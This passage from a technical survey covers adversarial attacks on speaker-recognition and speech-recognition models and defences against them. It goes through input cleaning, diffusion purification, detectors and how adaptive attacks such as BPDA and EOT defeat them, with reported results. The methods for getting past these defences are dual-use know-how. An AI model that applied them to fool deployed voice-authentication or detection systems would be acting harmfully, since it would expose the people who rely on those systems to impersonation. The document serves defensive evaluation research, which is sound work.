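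A leave-one-out experiment comes closer to testing protection against a family of manipulations missing from training. *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a system that trains a detector against several ready-made manipulations, such as compression and pitch shifting, while another component learns how much weight to give each one. Training on all of them gave an average accuracy of 0.74 under manipulation. This fell to 0.68 without EnCodec, a neural audio codec, to 0.70 without pitch shifting and to 0.71 without the Opus codec. Leaving out time stretching lowered the average by only 0.01.

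These manipulations are not perturbations computed against the detector, so the experiment covers a milder threat than PGD. The averages also don't show which manipulations lost accuracy. If the average covers seven manipulations, a drop of 0.06 could mean that accuracy fell by 0.42 on EnCodec alone, or slightly on all seven. The first would mean that training on the other manipulations did little to prepare the detector for EnCodec, and the second that training on EnCodec helped with the other six. Reporting accuracy on the omitted manipulation separately would distinguish the two.

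## Filtering or rebuilding the input before classification

Adversarial training fits a classifier to the perturbations used in training. Input cleaning leaves the classifier unchanged and alters each recording before classification. For a recording x, a cleaning step g and a classifier f, the defended system outputs f(g(x)). A developer can usually build g without any attacked recordings, so g is not designed for a particular norm or search method and might work on any perturbation. The developer can also put g in front of a classifier that someone else trained.

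The argument assumes that the perturbation is easier to destroy than the content. This is reasonable for a perturbation computed without the cleaning step, g. Such a perturbation depends on the exact values of thousands of samples, while people can understand speech even over a bad telephone line. But an attacker who knows about g can search within the same budget for a perturbation that survives it.

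### What each cleaning step discards

Quantisation rounds every sample to the nearest of a few levels. With 6 bits there are 64 levels between −1 and 1, about 0.031 apart. A change of 0.002 pushes roughly one sample in sixteen across a rounding boundary, and each of those jumps by the full 0.031, so the average shift over many samples is still 0.002. Quantisation therefore redistributes the perturbation across samples in loud passages without removing it, and erases it only in passages that stay below half a step, where the speech is erased too.

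Downsampling discards high frequencies. A recording reduced from 16,000 to 6,000 samples a second keeps nothing above 3,000 Hz, and interpolating back to the old rate doesn't restore what was lost. Average smoothing, which replaces each sample with the mean of its neighbours, also acts mainly on high frequencies. A three-sample average removes a 5,333 Hz tone but leaves a 1,000 Hz tone at 95% of its amplitude, so an attacker can use the lower frequencies. Median smoothing takes the middle value instead of the mean, which suppresses isolated spikes.

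Speech and music codecs such as MP3, AAC and Speex discard detail that their models treat as redundant or inaudible. At a constant bit rate, the encoder uses the same number of bits for every second of sound. At a variable bit rate, it uses more bits for sound that is harder to encode, so it alters the recording less.

Mel inversion reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram and builds a new waveform from it, discarding the phase and the fine detail within each frequency band. This is an odd choice for a classifier with a log-mel front end, which discards the same information anyway. A perfect inversion would give the classifier the same spectrogram as before, perturbation included, so any protection has to come from errors in the reconstruction.

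Linear predictive coding (LPC), an older speech method, predicts each sample from the p samples before it:

$$x[n] = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\, x[n-k] + e[n]$$

The coefficients a describe the shape of the vocal tract over a window of about 25 milliseconds, and e is the prediction error. The defence keeps the coefficients, replaces e with random noise and synthesises the speech again, so a perturbation can reach the classifier only by changing the coefficients.

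### Simulating an attacker who knows about the cleaning

The attacker now looks for a δ within the budget that maximises L(f(g(x + δ)), y). If g is differentiable, as averaging and downsampling are, the chain rule adds one more factor to the gradient and PGD works as usual.

Quantisation produces a stepped output, so the gradient through it is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction for changing the waveform. A perturbation that fools the system may still exist, and an attacker could find it by other means. This is gradient masking, in which a defence hides or corrupts the gradients that attacks use but does not remove the weakness. Tests that rely on those gradients then overstate the system's robustness.

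Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets round a missing gradient. The attacker runs the real cleaning step g to compute the loss and substitutes a smooth function ĝ when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) \;\approx\; J_{\hat g}(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

J is the matrix of derivatives of ĝ. The usual substitute is the identity, ĝ(x) = x, which makes J drop out, as in Carlini and Wagner's treatment of MP3 compression. The identity suits quantisation well because rounding leaves the average shift unchanged.

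BPDA's identity approximation works badly for some preprocessing steps. A codec might delay the sound by eight samples, or half a millisecond at 16 kHz. Nobody would hear the delay, but a 1,000 Hz tone completes half a cycle in that time. The approximation then gives the attacker a gradient with the wrong sign at that frequency, and each update makes the attack less effective. A step that rebuilds the waveform with new phases causes the same problem at every frequency. If BPDA fails against such a defence, a poor approximation may be the reason.

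Random cleaning steps need a further technique, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker draws the randomness R times and averages the gradients:

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \nabla_x L\big(f(g_{r_i}(x)), y\big)$$

The random error in this average shrinks with the square root of R, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

An attacker who knows that a defence filters or rebuilds the input can still use an attack computed without that knowledge. Accuracy under the best defence-aware attack therefore cannot be higher than under the unaware one. If a test measures higher accuracy under the aware attack, the search for that attack has failed to find the best one.

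### FAKEBOB against four borrowed defences

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019, *Who is Real Bob?*) introduced FAKEBOB, an attack that estimates gradients from queries, and tested it against four defences that had looked promising in speech recognition. Their target was a speaker recogniser that has a set of enrolled users and rejects any voice scoring below a threshold. With 100 recordings and a perturbation limit of 0.002, the attack succeeded 99% of the time when no defence was used.

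They also varied how far past the decision threshold the attack went. For low-confidence examples, the attack stops as soon as it succeeds, while for high-confidence ones it continues until it is past the threshold by some margin.

| Defence | Attack success, attacker unaware | Attack success, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | Near 0% at low confidence; no useful protection at high confidence | 90% within 250 iterations; 9% more needed a limit of 15,000 |
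| Downsampling | 17% at low confidence, 99% at high confidence | 100% within 200 iterations |
| Quantisation | No output for any voice | Not tested |
| Comparing partial transcripts | Detection no better than chance | Not tested |

With median smoothing, the system had to reject at least 35% of genuine attempts, up from 4.2%, to bring low-confidence attacks down to nearly zero. The two downsampling results use different rates, 90% of the original for the unaware attacker and half for the aware one. At half the rate, the attack needed fewer iterations than on the undefended system, possibly because the recogniser had become worse.

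Quantisation failed because the recogniser discards frames without speech before it scores a voice, and after rounding it classed every frame as silent. The fourth defence transcribes the first four-fifths of a recording and checks that the text agrees with the start of the full transcript. FAKEBOB changes who seems to be speaking but not the words, so the transcripts agree. The check relies on damage caused by attacks on speech recognition, which is absent in attacks on speaker recognition such as FAKEBOB.

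### Twenty-two transformations for speaker recognition

Chen and colleagues, whose 2022 tests of adversarial training appear above, also compared the widest range of cleaning steps. They tested four operations on samples, three frequency filters, seven codec settings and eight versions of their own method on a recogniser with ten enrolled speakers, using 1,000 test recordings. Their method uses k-means clustering to group short frames with similar features, then replaces each group with its average. The clustering starts from randomly chosen frames, so its result varies from run to run.

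This table gives accuracy when the attacker does not know about the cleaning. κ is the margin by which the Carlini-Wagner attack makes the wrong label outscore the others.

| Cleaning step | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0 | Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Average smoothing | 98% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| MP3, variable rate | 100% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
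| MP3, constant rate | 96% | 0% | 88% | 0.4% |
| Speex | 94% | 22% | 88% | 18% |
| Clustering frames | 94% | 21% | 91% | 42% |
| Quantisation | 87% | 67% | 87% | 50% |
| Added noise | 89% | 81% | 89% | 79% |

Average smoothing restores 97% accuracy against the κ = 0 attack but none against PGD, so testing it only with the κ = 0 attack would be misleading. That attack leaves its examples with no margin past the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance undoes it. How far an attack pushes examples past the boundary matters more than how loud it is. FGSM was louder than PGD, at 28.5 dB SNR against 31.3 dB, but nearly every cleaning step worked better against it. Even a test with an attacker unaware of the defence should therefore include high-confidence examples.

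Most of the 22 cleaning steps became ineffective once the attacker knew about them. Attacks using ordinary gradients defeated the smoothers and frequency filters. BPDA, with the identity function as its approximation, defeated quantisation and the variable-rate codecs. It lowered accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack by 70 percentage points for variable-rate AAC and 60 for variable-rate MP3, while making the perturbation at most about 4 dB louder. EOT defeated added noise and clustering in white-box attacks.

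Constant-rate codecs resisted BPDA. The L2 attack, which has no cap on perturbation size, still fooled the system, but it needed larger perturbations, with an SNR of about 33 dB for AAC and 35 dB for MP3, compared with 53 dB without a defence. Under PGD and FGSM, BPDA did no better than ignoring the codec, which counts as a failed search by the check above. Chen's team attribute the failure to BPDA's approximation of the codec as the identity function, because these codecs shift the sound in time and their output differs greatly from their input. They suggest aligning the two waveforms before computing the gradient.

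The results for FAKEBOB, which needs no gradient through the codec, suggest what a better search might find. When it queried the system with the codec in place, accuracy fell from 76% to 23% for constant-rate AAC and from 71% to 54% for constant-rate MP3. With variable-rate codecs, this codec-aware version of FAKEBOB did worse than the unaware one. Each type of codec looked robust to one of the two attacks but not the other, so testing with a single adaptive attack would have missed half of the weaknesses.

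### Cleaning combined with adversarial training

Chen and colleagues also built some of the cleaning steps into the PGD-trained speaker identifier described earlier, and retrained it with each one. Without cleaning, it kept 54% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.002. Average smoothing, median smoothing and downsampling lowered this to between 43% and 44%. Added noise raised it to 59%, quantisation to 64% and clustering to 86%.

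The 86% accuracy was measured against an attacker who averaged over 50 draws of the clustering and used steps of a fifth of the budget. The team then tried more draws and smaller steps on 1,000 of the recordings until the accuracy stopped falling, at 61%, with 275 draws and steps of a twentieth of the budget. A similar search for smaller steps took the model without clustering down to 47%, so the advantage of clustering shrank from 32 points to 14.

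It is still a real gain as far as this search shows, and each attack example now takes 27,500 gradient computations instead of 100. The experiment also shows why a report on a random defence should plot accuracy against the number of draws. Accuracy settled after about 50 draws with added noise but took more than five times as many with the clustering, a difference that can't be seen from the 86% figure.

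Clustering and added noise each raised accuracy under Kenansville, the signal-processing attack, from almost zero to 40%. This gain may not show protection against an unseen family of attacks, even though neither the training nor the cleaning used Kenansville, because the attack may have stopped at too mild a distortion. Kenansville uses the system's yes-or-no answers to set how much it distorts the speech, and a randomised system gives inconsistent answers. Repeating each query and taking the majority answer would show whether the attack stopped too early.

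### WaveGuard and the cost of surviving mel inversion

The best evidence for mel inversion and LPC comes from speech recognition. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) uses cleaning to detect attacks. It transcribes a recording before and after cleaning and flags it if the two transcripts differ by more than a set amount. Like other cleaning defences, it relies on the attack being fragile, so cleaning should remove a planted phrase from the transcript but keep the words actually spoken.

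An aware attacker needs the recogniser to output the chosen phrase τ both times, and so minimises two losses together:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(x+\delta,\, \tau\big) + L\big(g(x+\delta),\, \tau\big) \qquad \text{with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The team used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for this. Using the identity function to approximate the gradient worked well enough for quantisation and filtering but not for mel inversion or LPC, so they wrote differentiable versions of those two and of downsampling to compute the gradients. The table shows detection accuracy on an equal mix of attacked and clean recordings, so guessing gives 50%. The unaware attack is Carlini and Wagner's. The last column gives the average peak amplitude, on the −1 to 1 scale, of the perturbations that finally made the detector useless.

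| Cleaning step | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware, limit 0.015 | Peak that broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | 0.003 |
| Quantisation | 98.5% | 50% | 0.007 |
| Downsampling | 100% | 50% | 0.010 |
| LPC | 100% | 86% | 0.066 |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 95.5% | 0.075 |

Without any defence, the attack needed a peak of about 0.0025. Filtering hardly raised that, while mel inversion raised it about thirtyfold, to a level only 15 dB below the speech. An attack that loud is easy to hear, so mel inversion does seem to hinder the attacker on this task.

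Mel inversion will probably protect a classifier less than it protected the speech recogniser here, because the attacker had to make the recogniser output an exact phrase twice, which is much harder than causing one wrong label. The search for a perturbation also seems to have worked poorly. At the limit of 0.015, with mel inversion in the loop, it produced the target phrase on the uncleaned recording in only 34% of cases, although the plain attack did so every time with a much smaller perturbation. The optimiser may have got stuck between its two goals while better solutions existed.

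Hussain's team also tested a universal perturbation that garbles the transcript without targeting a specific phrase. Even when the attacker did not know about the defence, detection accuracy was lower, between 83% and 92%, because an attack that only damages the transcript leaves a smaller difference for the detector to find.

### A vocoder that kept 99.5% accuracy, and then 0.8%

A vocoder does the same job as mel inversion but uses a trained network. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) puts a vocoder called Parallel WaveGAN in front of a network that identifies 40 speakers. The vocoder generates a new waveform from random noise and the log-mel spectrogram of the incoming recording. It was trained on ordinary speech, without any attacks.

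The team ran each attack twice, once with BPDA and once with exact gradients through the vocoder, which is a differentiable network. BIM in the table is PGD without the random start. The last column shows results for a rival model that the team trained with PGD at a budget of 0.001.

| Attack | No defence | Vocoder, approximate gradients | Vocoder, exact gradients | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
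| None | 100% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| BIM, 0.0001 | 83.4% | 99.4% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| BIM, 0.001 | 2.3% | 99.7% | 36.4% | 90.3% |
| BIM, 0.01 | 0% | 99.5% | 0.8% | 19.8% |
| BIM, 0.2 | 0% | 92.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 1.4% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 4.4% |

At a budget of 0.01, accuracy drops from 99.5% to 0.8% when the attacker uses the correct gradient. The vocoder had masked the gradient because it generates a waveform with its own phases. A gradient computed on its output therefore gives little information about which way to move the input samples.

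The approximate results were suspect even before anyone computed the exact ones. Joshi's team note that speech samples roughly follow a Laplace distribution, with most of them close to zero. In such a recording with an RMS of 0.05, only about one sample in 300 exceeds 0.2, so an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can cancel nearly the whole recording. No system can pick the right speaker out of 40 from near-silence 92% of the time, so the attack must have been failing. More computation did not reveal the problem. With 100 iterations and ten random restarts, the approximate attack still left accuracy above 99% because it kept following a bad direction.

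Using exact gradients also changes the comparison with adversarial training. At a budget of 0.001, the same as in training, the PGD-trained model gets 90% right and the vocoder 36%. The vocoder does better under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but that attack's search ran for only ten iterations at each setting.

The study's main result is that the vocoder combined with added Gaussian noise averages 93% accuracy over twelve attacks, against 52% for the undefended system. That average is for attacks using approximate gradients. With exact gradients, the published accuracies for the same twelve attacks average 76%. Much of the remaining accuracy comes from the noise. At a budget of 0.01, added noise alone, with the classifier retrained to tolerate it, kept 98% accuracy, while noise followed by the vocoder kept 87% under exact gradients.

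Even those figures may be too high. Raising the number of iterations to 50 lowered the combined defence from 97% to about 71% at 0.01, even with approximate gradients. Because the noise is fresh at each iteration, a longer attack partly averages over the randomness, much as EOT does on purpose.

Joshi and colleagues also tested DefenseGAN, a method from image research that searches for the output of a generative network closest to the input. They list the search's non-differentiability as an advantage because it makes adaptive attacks harder to build, but this helps only against attackers who don't work around it. With BPDA alone, DefenseGAN's accuracy was already down to 24% at 0.001.

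### AudioPure, step by step

Diffusion models offer a more thorough way to rebuild a recording. They learn to remove noise by training on clean speech mixed with a known amount of Gaussian noise, which they have to predict. In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used DiffWave, a published diffusion model for waveforms, to build a defence called AudioPure. AudioPure needs no attacked recordings and no change to the classifier.

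The defence begins by adding noise to the incoming recording. DiffWave divides the path from clean speech to pure noise into 200 steps, and step n adds noise with variance βₙ. Adding the noise of the first n* steps all at once gives

$$x_{n^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{n^*}}\; x_{\text{adv}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{n^*}}\; z, \qquad \bar\alpha_{n^*} = \prod_{i=1}^{n^*} (1-\beta_i)$$

where z is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The model then walks back to step zero. At each step, its network ε_θ predicts the noise in the current waveform, and the defence subtracts a share of it and adds a little fresh noise:

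$$x_{n-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_n}}\Big(x_n - \frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_n, n)\Big) + \sqrt{\tilde\beta_n}\; z'$$

Here z′ is new Gaussian noise and β̃ₙ is its variance, which is smaller than βₙ after the first step. Wu's team found that using βₙ instead, which had worked equally well for images, left the audio noisy and lowered accuracy. After n* such steps, the front end computes a spectrogram from the cleaned waveform and the classifier labels it.

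### How much noise to add

The number of steps n* must be large enough to remove the perturbation but small enough to preserve the speech. Suppose β starts at 0.0001 and grows by 0.0001 with each step. Three steps then add noise with an RMS of about 0.025, which is twelve times the L-infinity budget of 0.002 and half the level of a recording with an RMS of 0.05. Ten steps add noise with an RMS of about 0.074, which is louder than the speech.

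Wu and colleagues measured the balance on recordings of the digits zero to nine. Each entry is the accuracy under ten steps of L-infinity PGD.

| Attack budget | No cleaning | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3% | 94% | 90% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.004 | 0% | 76% | 89% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.008 | 0% | 27% | 70% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 0% | 21% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

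The best number of steps rises from one to five as the attack budget grows eightfold. A defender has to choose the number without knowing how strong the attack will be, and the team's default is three. Against the faintest attack, three steps score five points lower than one, but they avoid the collapse seen with a single step at a budget of 0.008.

With ten PGD steps, accuracy stays between 63% and 68% across perturbation budgets. The noise may be swamping perturbations of every size. But when a larger budget does not make an attack more successful, that is also a sign of misleading gradients, and ten steps are few for a system this random. A longer attack, averaged over many draws, would distinguish these explanations.

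The common explanation, that the added noise drowns out the perturbation and the model then restores the speech, is incomplete under the illustrative schedule. A perturbation that changes all 16,000 samples by 0.002 has an L2 norm of 0.253. The noise after three steps has a standard deviation of 0.025 along the direction of the perturbation, a tenth of that norm, so somebody who knew the perturbation could easily tell whether a noisy recording contained it. Hiding it would take noise about five times as loud as the speech.

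So the noise weakens the perturbation's effect, but the denoiser has to do much of the removal. It keeps what resembles the speech it was trained on and removes the rest. Most computed perturbations sound like hiss, so the denoiser should remove them. There is less reason to expect the defence to work against an attack that makes speech-like changes, and resynthesised speech is the obvious way to test this.

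### Results across norms and against queries

For the main test, Wu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. They computed gradients through the denoising with the adjoint method, which avoids storing every intermediate value by solving a second equation backwards. They set the L2 limit at 0.253, which on one-second clips allows the same total energy as the L-infinity limit of 0.002. The rival defence was a model adversarially trained on ten-step L-infinity PGD at 0.002. In the last column, an image-style diffusion model that cleans the mel spectrogram replaces DiffWave.

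| Attack | No defence | PGD-trained | AudioPure | Spectrogram version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| L-infinity PGD, 10 steps | 3% | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| L-infinity PGD, 100 steps | 1% | 71% | 84% | 71% |
| L2 PGD, 10 steps | 2% | 73% | 89% | 74% |
| L2 PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 65% | 84% | 49% |
| FAKEBOB | 21% | 92% | 86% | – |

Average smoothing, median smoothing, downsampling and two frequency filters all did about as badly as no defence, with at most 6% accuracy under any of the PGD attacks.

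AudioPure removes 87% of the added errors under L-infinity PGD with 100 steps, 87% under L2 PGD and 86% under FAKEBOB. The PGD-trained model removes 71%, 65% and 90%. AudioPure was not built around any norm, so one would hope for such even results. Adversarial training also carried over fairly well to the L2 attack, losing only six points of accuracy, and it did better than AudioPure against FAKEBOB.

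How well cleaning the spectrogram works can depend heavily on the attack. The spectrogram version beat AudioPure under ten steps of L-infinity PGD but trailed it by 35 points under 100 steps of L2 PGD. Wu's team suggest that the spectrogram gives the diffusion model too little information. Whatever the reason, training a diffusion model without attacks does not guarantee that it will resist attacks under every norm.

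The defence also worked with other classifiers. Under 70 steps of L-infinity PGD, four networks with spectrogram input had between 79% and 85% accuracy. A raw-waveform network's accuracy fell from 94% without an attack to 70% under the same attack.

### The claim about unseen attacks

Wu and colleagues aim to defend against "diverse unseen adversarial examples" and conclude that AudioPure is more effective than adversarial training against attacks not used in that training. Their results support this for L2 perturbations of one-second spoken digits. The FAKEBOB results favour adversarial training, although FAKEBOB obeys the L-infinity limit used in the training and differs from the training attack only in its search method.

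The claim is broader than the attacks tested, which all add a small signal to the waveform, the kind of disturbance a denoiser is meant to remove. The main comparison includes no attacks that filter the audio, warp its timing or resynthesise the voice. L-infinity PGD may not have been unseen, however. If the team used the table of budgets to choose the default of three steps, they used that attack to help tune the defence, and only the L2 attack and FAKEBOB were held out.

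Given what happened to the vocoder, how much the 84% can be trusted depends on how sound the gradients are. Several results suggest they are sound. Accuracy levelled off after about 70 PGD steps, and averaging over more draws of the noise barely changed it. With the default of three steps, accuracy fell as the budget rose. FAKEBOB did no better than PGD, as expected with sound gradients, but this is weak support because random defences disturb FAKEBOB's estimates.

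The adjoint method is most worth rechecking because it recomputes the waveform's path backwards, and small numerical errors along the way can distort the gradient. Because there are only three denoising steps, a tester could store all the intermediate values and use ordinary backpropagation, which avoids those errors. The two gradients should agree closely when the random draws are the same. If they don't, the accuracy needs measuring again.

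### Purifiers that learn from attacks

Some newer purifiers are trained on a particular attack, so they lose the main attraction of cleaning, which is that it doesn't depend on knowing the attack. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) trains a network to predict which noise to add to a recording so that the speaker verifier works correctly again. The simpler of its two versions adds the predicted noise directly and is trained on recordings attacked with 20 steps of L2 PGD, computed on the ECAPA speaker network. The other version mixes the noise in as a diffusion model does, and a diffusion denoiser can then improve the sound.

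L2 PGD is a known attack for the version trained on it. The study also trains a comparison method, the diffusion purifier DAP, on the same attacked data as its own diffusion-style version. AudioPure, another comparison method, uses a model trained only on genuine speech. A table comparing all of these under L2 PGD would therefore mix defences trained on the attack with one that was not.

The study runs AudioPure with a single diffusion step by default, because fewer steps degrade the speech less. On the digit recordings, one step was the best setting at a budget of 0.002, but accuracy with one step fell to 27% at 0.008 and to zero at 0.016. Speaker verification may behave differently, but a comparison at larger budgets should give AudioPure more steps, or it will understate how well the defence can work.

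AudioPure-SSNI, another comparison method, chooses the number of steps for each recording based on how the predicted noise changes along the path. This could ease the problem of using one setting for every attack strength. An attacker could also exploit it, using a perturbation that makes the recording look clean so that it gets few steps. Choosing a whole number of steps has no useful gradient, so an attack that backpropagates only through the denoising would treat the number as fixed. A fair test would also attack the rule that picks the number, for instance by running PGD at each possible number of steps and keeping any example that fools the complete system.

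## Detecting attacks and certifying predictions

A cleaning step has to return a recording that the classifier can still use, while a detector only has to flag that something is wrong so that the system can refuse the recording. A certificate gives a size below which no added signal can change the label. This guarantee is a theorem that holds however the attacker computed the perturbation, though it covers only very faint signals. Developers often say that detectors work against any method of attack too, but that depends on how the detector was built. Some developers train a detector as an ordinary two-class classifier on attacked and clean recordings. Others check for a property that clean audio has and attacked audio should lack, which requires few or no attack examples.

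### Detectors trained on attack examples

In *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell apart clean speech, FGSM and several kinds of PGD attack on speaker recognition, and held out all versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. They then tested whether it could tell if two recordings contained the same attack. They measured its equal error rate, the error at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common, which is 50% for guessing. The rate was 8% to 13% for familiar attacks and 37% to 44% for the held-out ones.

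The study also tested whether the system could recognise that an attack was new. The equal error rate was 19% when every recording contained an attack, and 37% when some were clean. The study's headline figure is 19%, which applies only when something else has already detected an attack.

Some of this difficulty may arise because the attacks are faint, rather than because they are new to the network. A related network, trained on all the attacks to estimate their loudness, mistook 20% of perturbations at 60 dB SNR for clean speech, but only 4% at 50 dB and under 1% at 30 dB. Carlini-Wagner attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works, so they would be harder to detect even for a network trained on them.

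Some of the same researchers later ran a more direct test in *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification* (Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues, 2024). They attacked four speaker identifiers in four ways and trained a detector on the results. A denoiser estimates the clean recording, and the detector examines what is left after subtracting that estimate. They retrained the detector four times, leaving out a different attack each time.

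| Attack left out | Equal error rate on that attack | Equal error rate on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 14.7% | 7.1% |
| PGD, L2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 5.1% | 8.5% |
| FGSM | 4.5% | 8.6% |

With all four attacks in training, the detector's overall error rate was 8.9%. Even when FGSM and L-infinity PGD were left out of training, the detector caught them more easily than the attacks it had trained on, presumably because the remaining attacks leave similar or fainter traces. Carlini-Wagner was again the hardest. The table doesn't show how much leaving it out of training raised the error, because it doesn't give the fully trained detector's error on Carlini-Wagner alone. If that error is also near 14%, the attack is hard to detect even with training on it.

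According to the study, unknown attacks lower the AUC by no more than 0.03. The results on test sets that mix the unknown attack with three familiar ones are consistent with that claim. But on Carlini-Wagner alone, the AUC was 0.916, 0.045 below the fully trained detector's score on all four attacks.

In both studies, the attacker tried to fool only the speaker model. An attacker who has the detector's weights can add its output to the loss and attack both networks at once, so these results apply to attackers who don't know the detector exists.

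*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) argues that nobody can list every possible attack setting, so a two-class detector may overfit to the attacks it has seen. For speaker verification, it proposes a one-class detector that models genuine speech and flags whatever doesn't fit. The argument is reasonable, but the paper's experiments use only PGD-based attacks, and it leaves tests against other types to future work.

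### Why the false-alarm rate has to come first

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that flags every recording catches every attack. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) compare transcripts as WaveGuard does, using transcripts from before and after two steps of diffusion cleaning. Their detector caught 94% to 98% of Carlini-Wagner attacks but also flagged 19% to 24% of clean recordings.

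If one recording in a thousand contained an attack, this detector would raise over 190 false alarms for each attack it caught. A detector that caught only 80% of attacks but flagged just 1% of clean recordings would raise about twelve, few enough that an operator might check them.

AUC hides this difference because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. A detector that gives half of all attacks an unmistakable score and can't tell the other half from clean speech has an AUC of 0.75, and it catches about 50% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A detector whose clean and attacked scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width can have the same AUC but catch only about 9% of attacks at that false-alarm rate.

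Equal error rate uses a different threshold for each attack, while a working detector has one threshold for all of them. For a test on unseen attacks, the tester should set the threshold on clean recordings alone, say at 1% false alarms, and keep it fixed. The clean set has to be large, because a detector that raises no false alarms on 100 clean recordings could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%. The set should also include recordings with ordinary noise and compression, which a detector may mistake for an attack.

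Attack examples can also influence a detector that never trains on them. Hussain and colleagues used attacked recordings to set the threshold for their WaveGuard detector. Kühne's team used a tenth of their Carlini-Wagner examples to choose the threshold and the number of cleaning steps. They describe the method as detecting unknown attacks, but Carlini-Wagner was the only attack they tested.

### Temporal dependency

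The best-known property checks come from speech recognition, so their results are only indirect evidence about classifiers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, developed the kind of partial-transcript check that FAKEBOB evaded. A recogniser should transcribe the first half of a sentence the same way whether or not the second half follows, so their detector flags a recording if the two transcripts of that half differ in too many words.

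In one example, the first half of a clean recording, transcribed alone, gave almost the same words as it did within the full recording. After an attack made the full recording transcribe as "this is an adversarial example", the first half alone gave "thes on adequate". The attacker had computed the perturbation to produce the phrase from the whole recording, and the first half was not enough to produce the start of the phrase.

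Using half of each recording, the check reached an AUC of 0.936 on one set of speech and 0.930 on another. A small recurrent network trained on attacked and clean examples reached 0.712 and 0.645. Yang's team did not run the check on one-second spoken commands, which they considered too short. The check might work better with a speaker identifier, since the speaker stays the same throughout a recording.

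Yang and colleagues also attacked their own detector. Perturbing only the first part of a recording worked 2% of the time, and joining two separately attacked parts failed. A third attack optimised the transcripts of the first part and of the whole recording together. It lowered the detector's AUC to 0.61 when attacker and defender both used the first half. Testing a random fraction of each recording instead raised the AUC to 0.89, or to 0.79 if the attacker had prepared for three different fractions. They concluded that the random version was robust.

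*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) found a reason to doubt this. The attacks had no size limit, so they should eventually have succeeded every time. The paper's own attack resembles the third one and minimises

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\, \tau\big) + L\big(f((x+\delta)_k),\, \tau_k\big)$$

where τ is the phrase to plant, the subscript k marks the first part of the recording, and τₖ is the matching start of the phrase. The attack sets the length of τₖ from what the recogniser currently outputs for the first part. It requires success at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the recording at once, and in practice the fractions in between worked too.

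Every attacked recording produced the planted phrase and passed the detector. Evading the detector raised the median peak of the perturbation by about 1 dB, from 41 to 46 steps of the 16-bit scale (about 0.00125 to 0.0014 of full scale). The paper re-tested thirteen defences, this one and twelve for images, and bypassed every one, although the original papers for nearly all of them included adaptive tests.

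The check can also fail against an attacker who knows nothing about it. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) introduced the attack that removes faint parts of the speech, and reports an AUC of 0.527 for the check against it, barely better than guessing. Kenansville doesn't try to make the transcript contain a chosen phrase. It probably garbles the start of a sentence in much the same way whether or not the rest follows, so the two transcripts agree.

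### DistriBlock

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, look for signs that the recogniser is unsure. At every time step, a recogniser gives a probability to each possible token, such as a character or part of a word. DistriBlock computes six statistics from these probabilities:

- the median, the maximum and the minimum,
- the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens,
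- two measures of how much the probabilities change by the next step.

It summarises each statistic over the whole recording by its mean, median, minimum or maximum, which gives 24 scores.

The simplest version fits a bell curve to the values of one score on clean recordings and flags any recording whose score is too unlikely under that curve. The median token probability, averaged over time, was the best score overall. Pizarro's team found this surprising and could not fully explain it. A possible reason is that a recogniser gives almost no probability to a typical wrong token when it is confident, and more when it is less certain. A second version feeds all the scores to a small neural network trained on 80 Carlini-Wagner examples and 80 clean recordings.

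The table gives AUC averaged over seven recognisers in four languages.

| Attack | Temporal dependency | DistriBlock, one score | DistriBlock, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Masked (psychoacoustic) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PGD | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Kenansville | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Genetic | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

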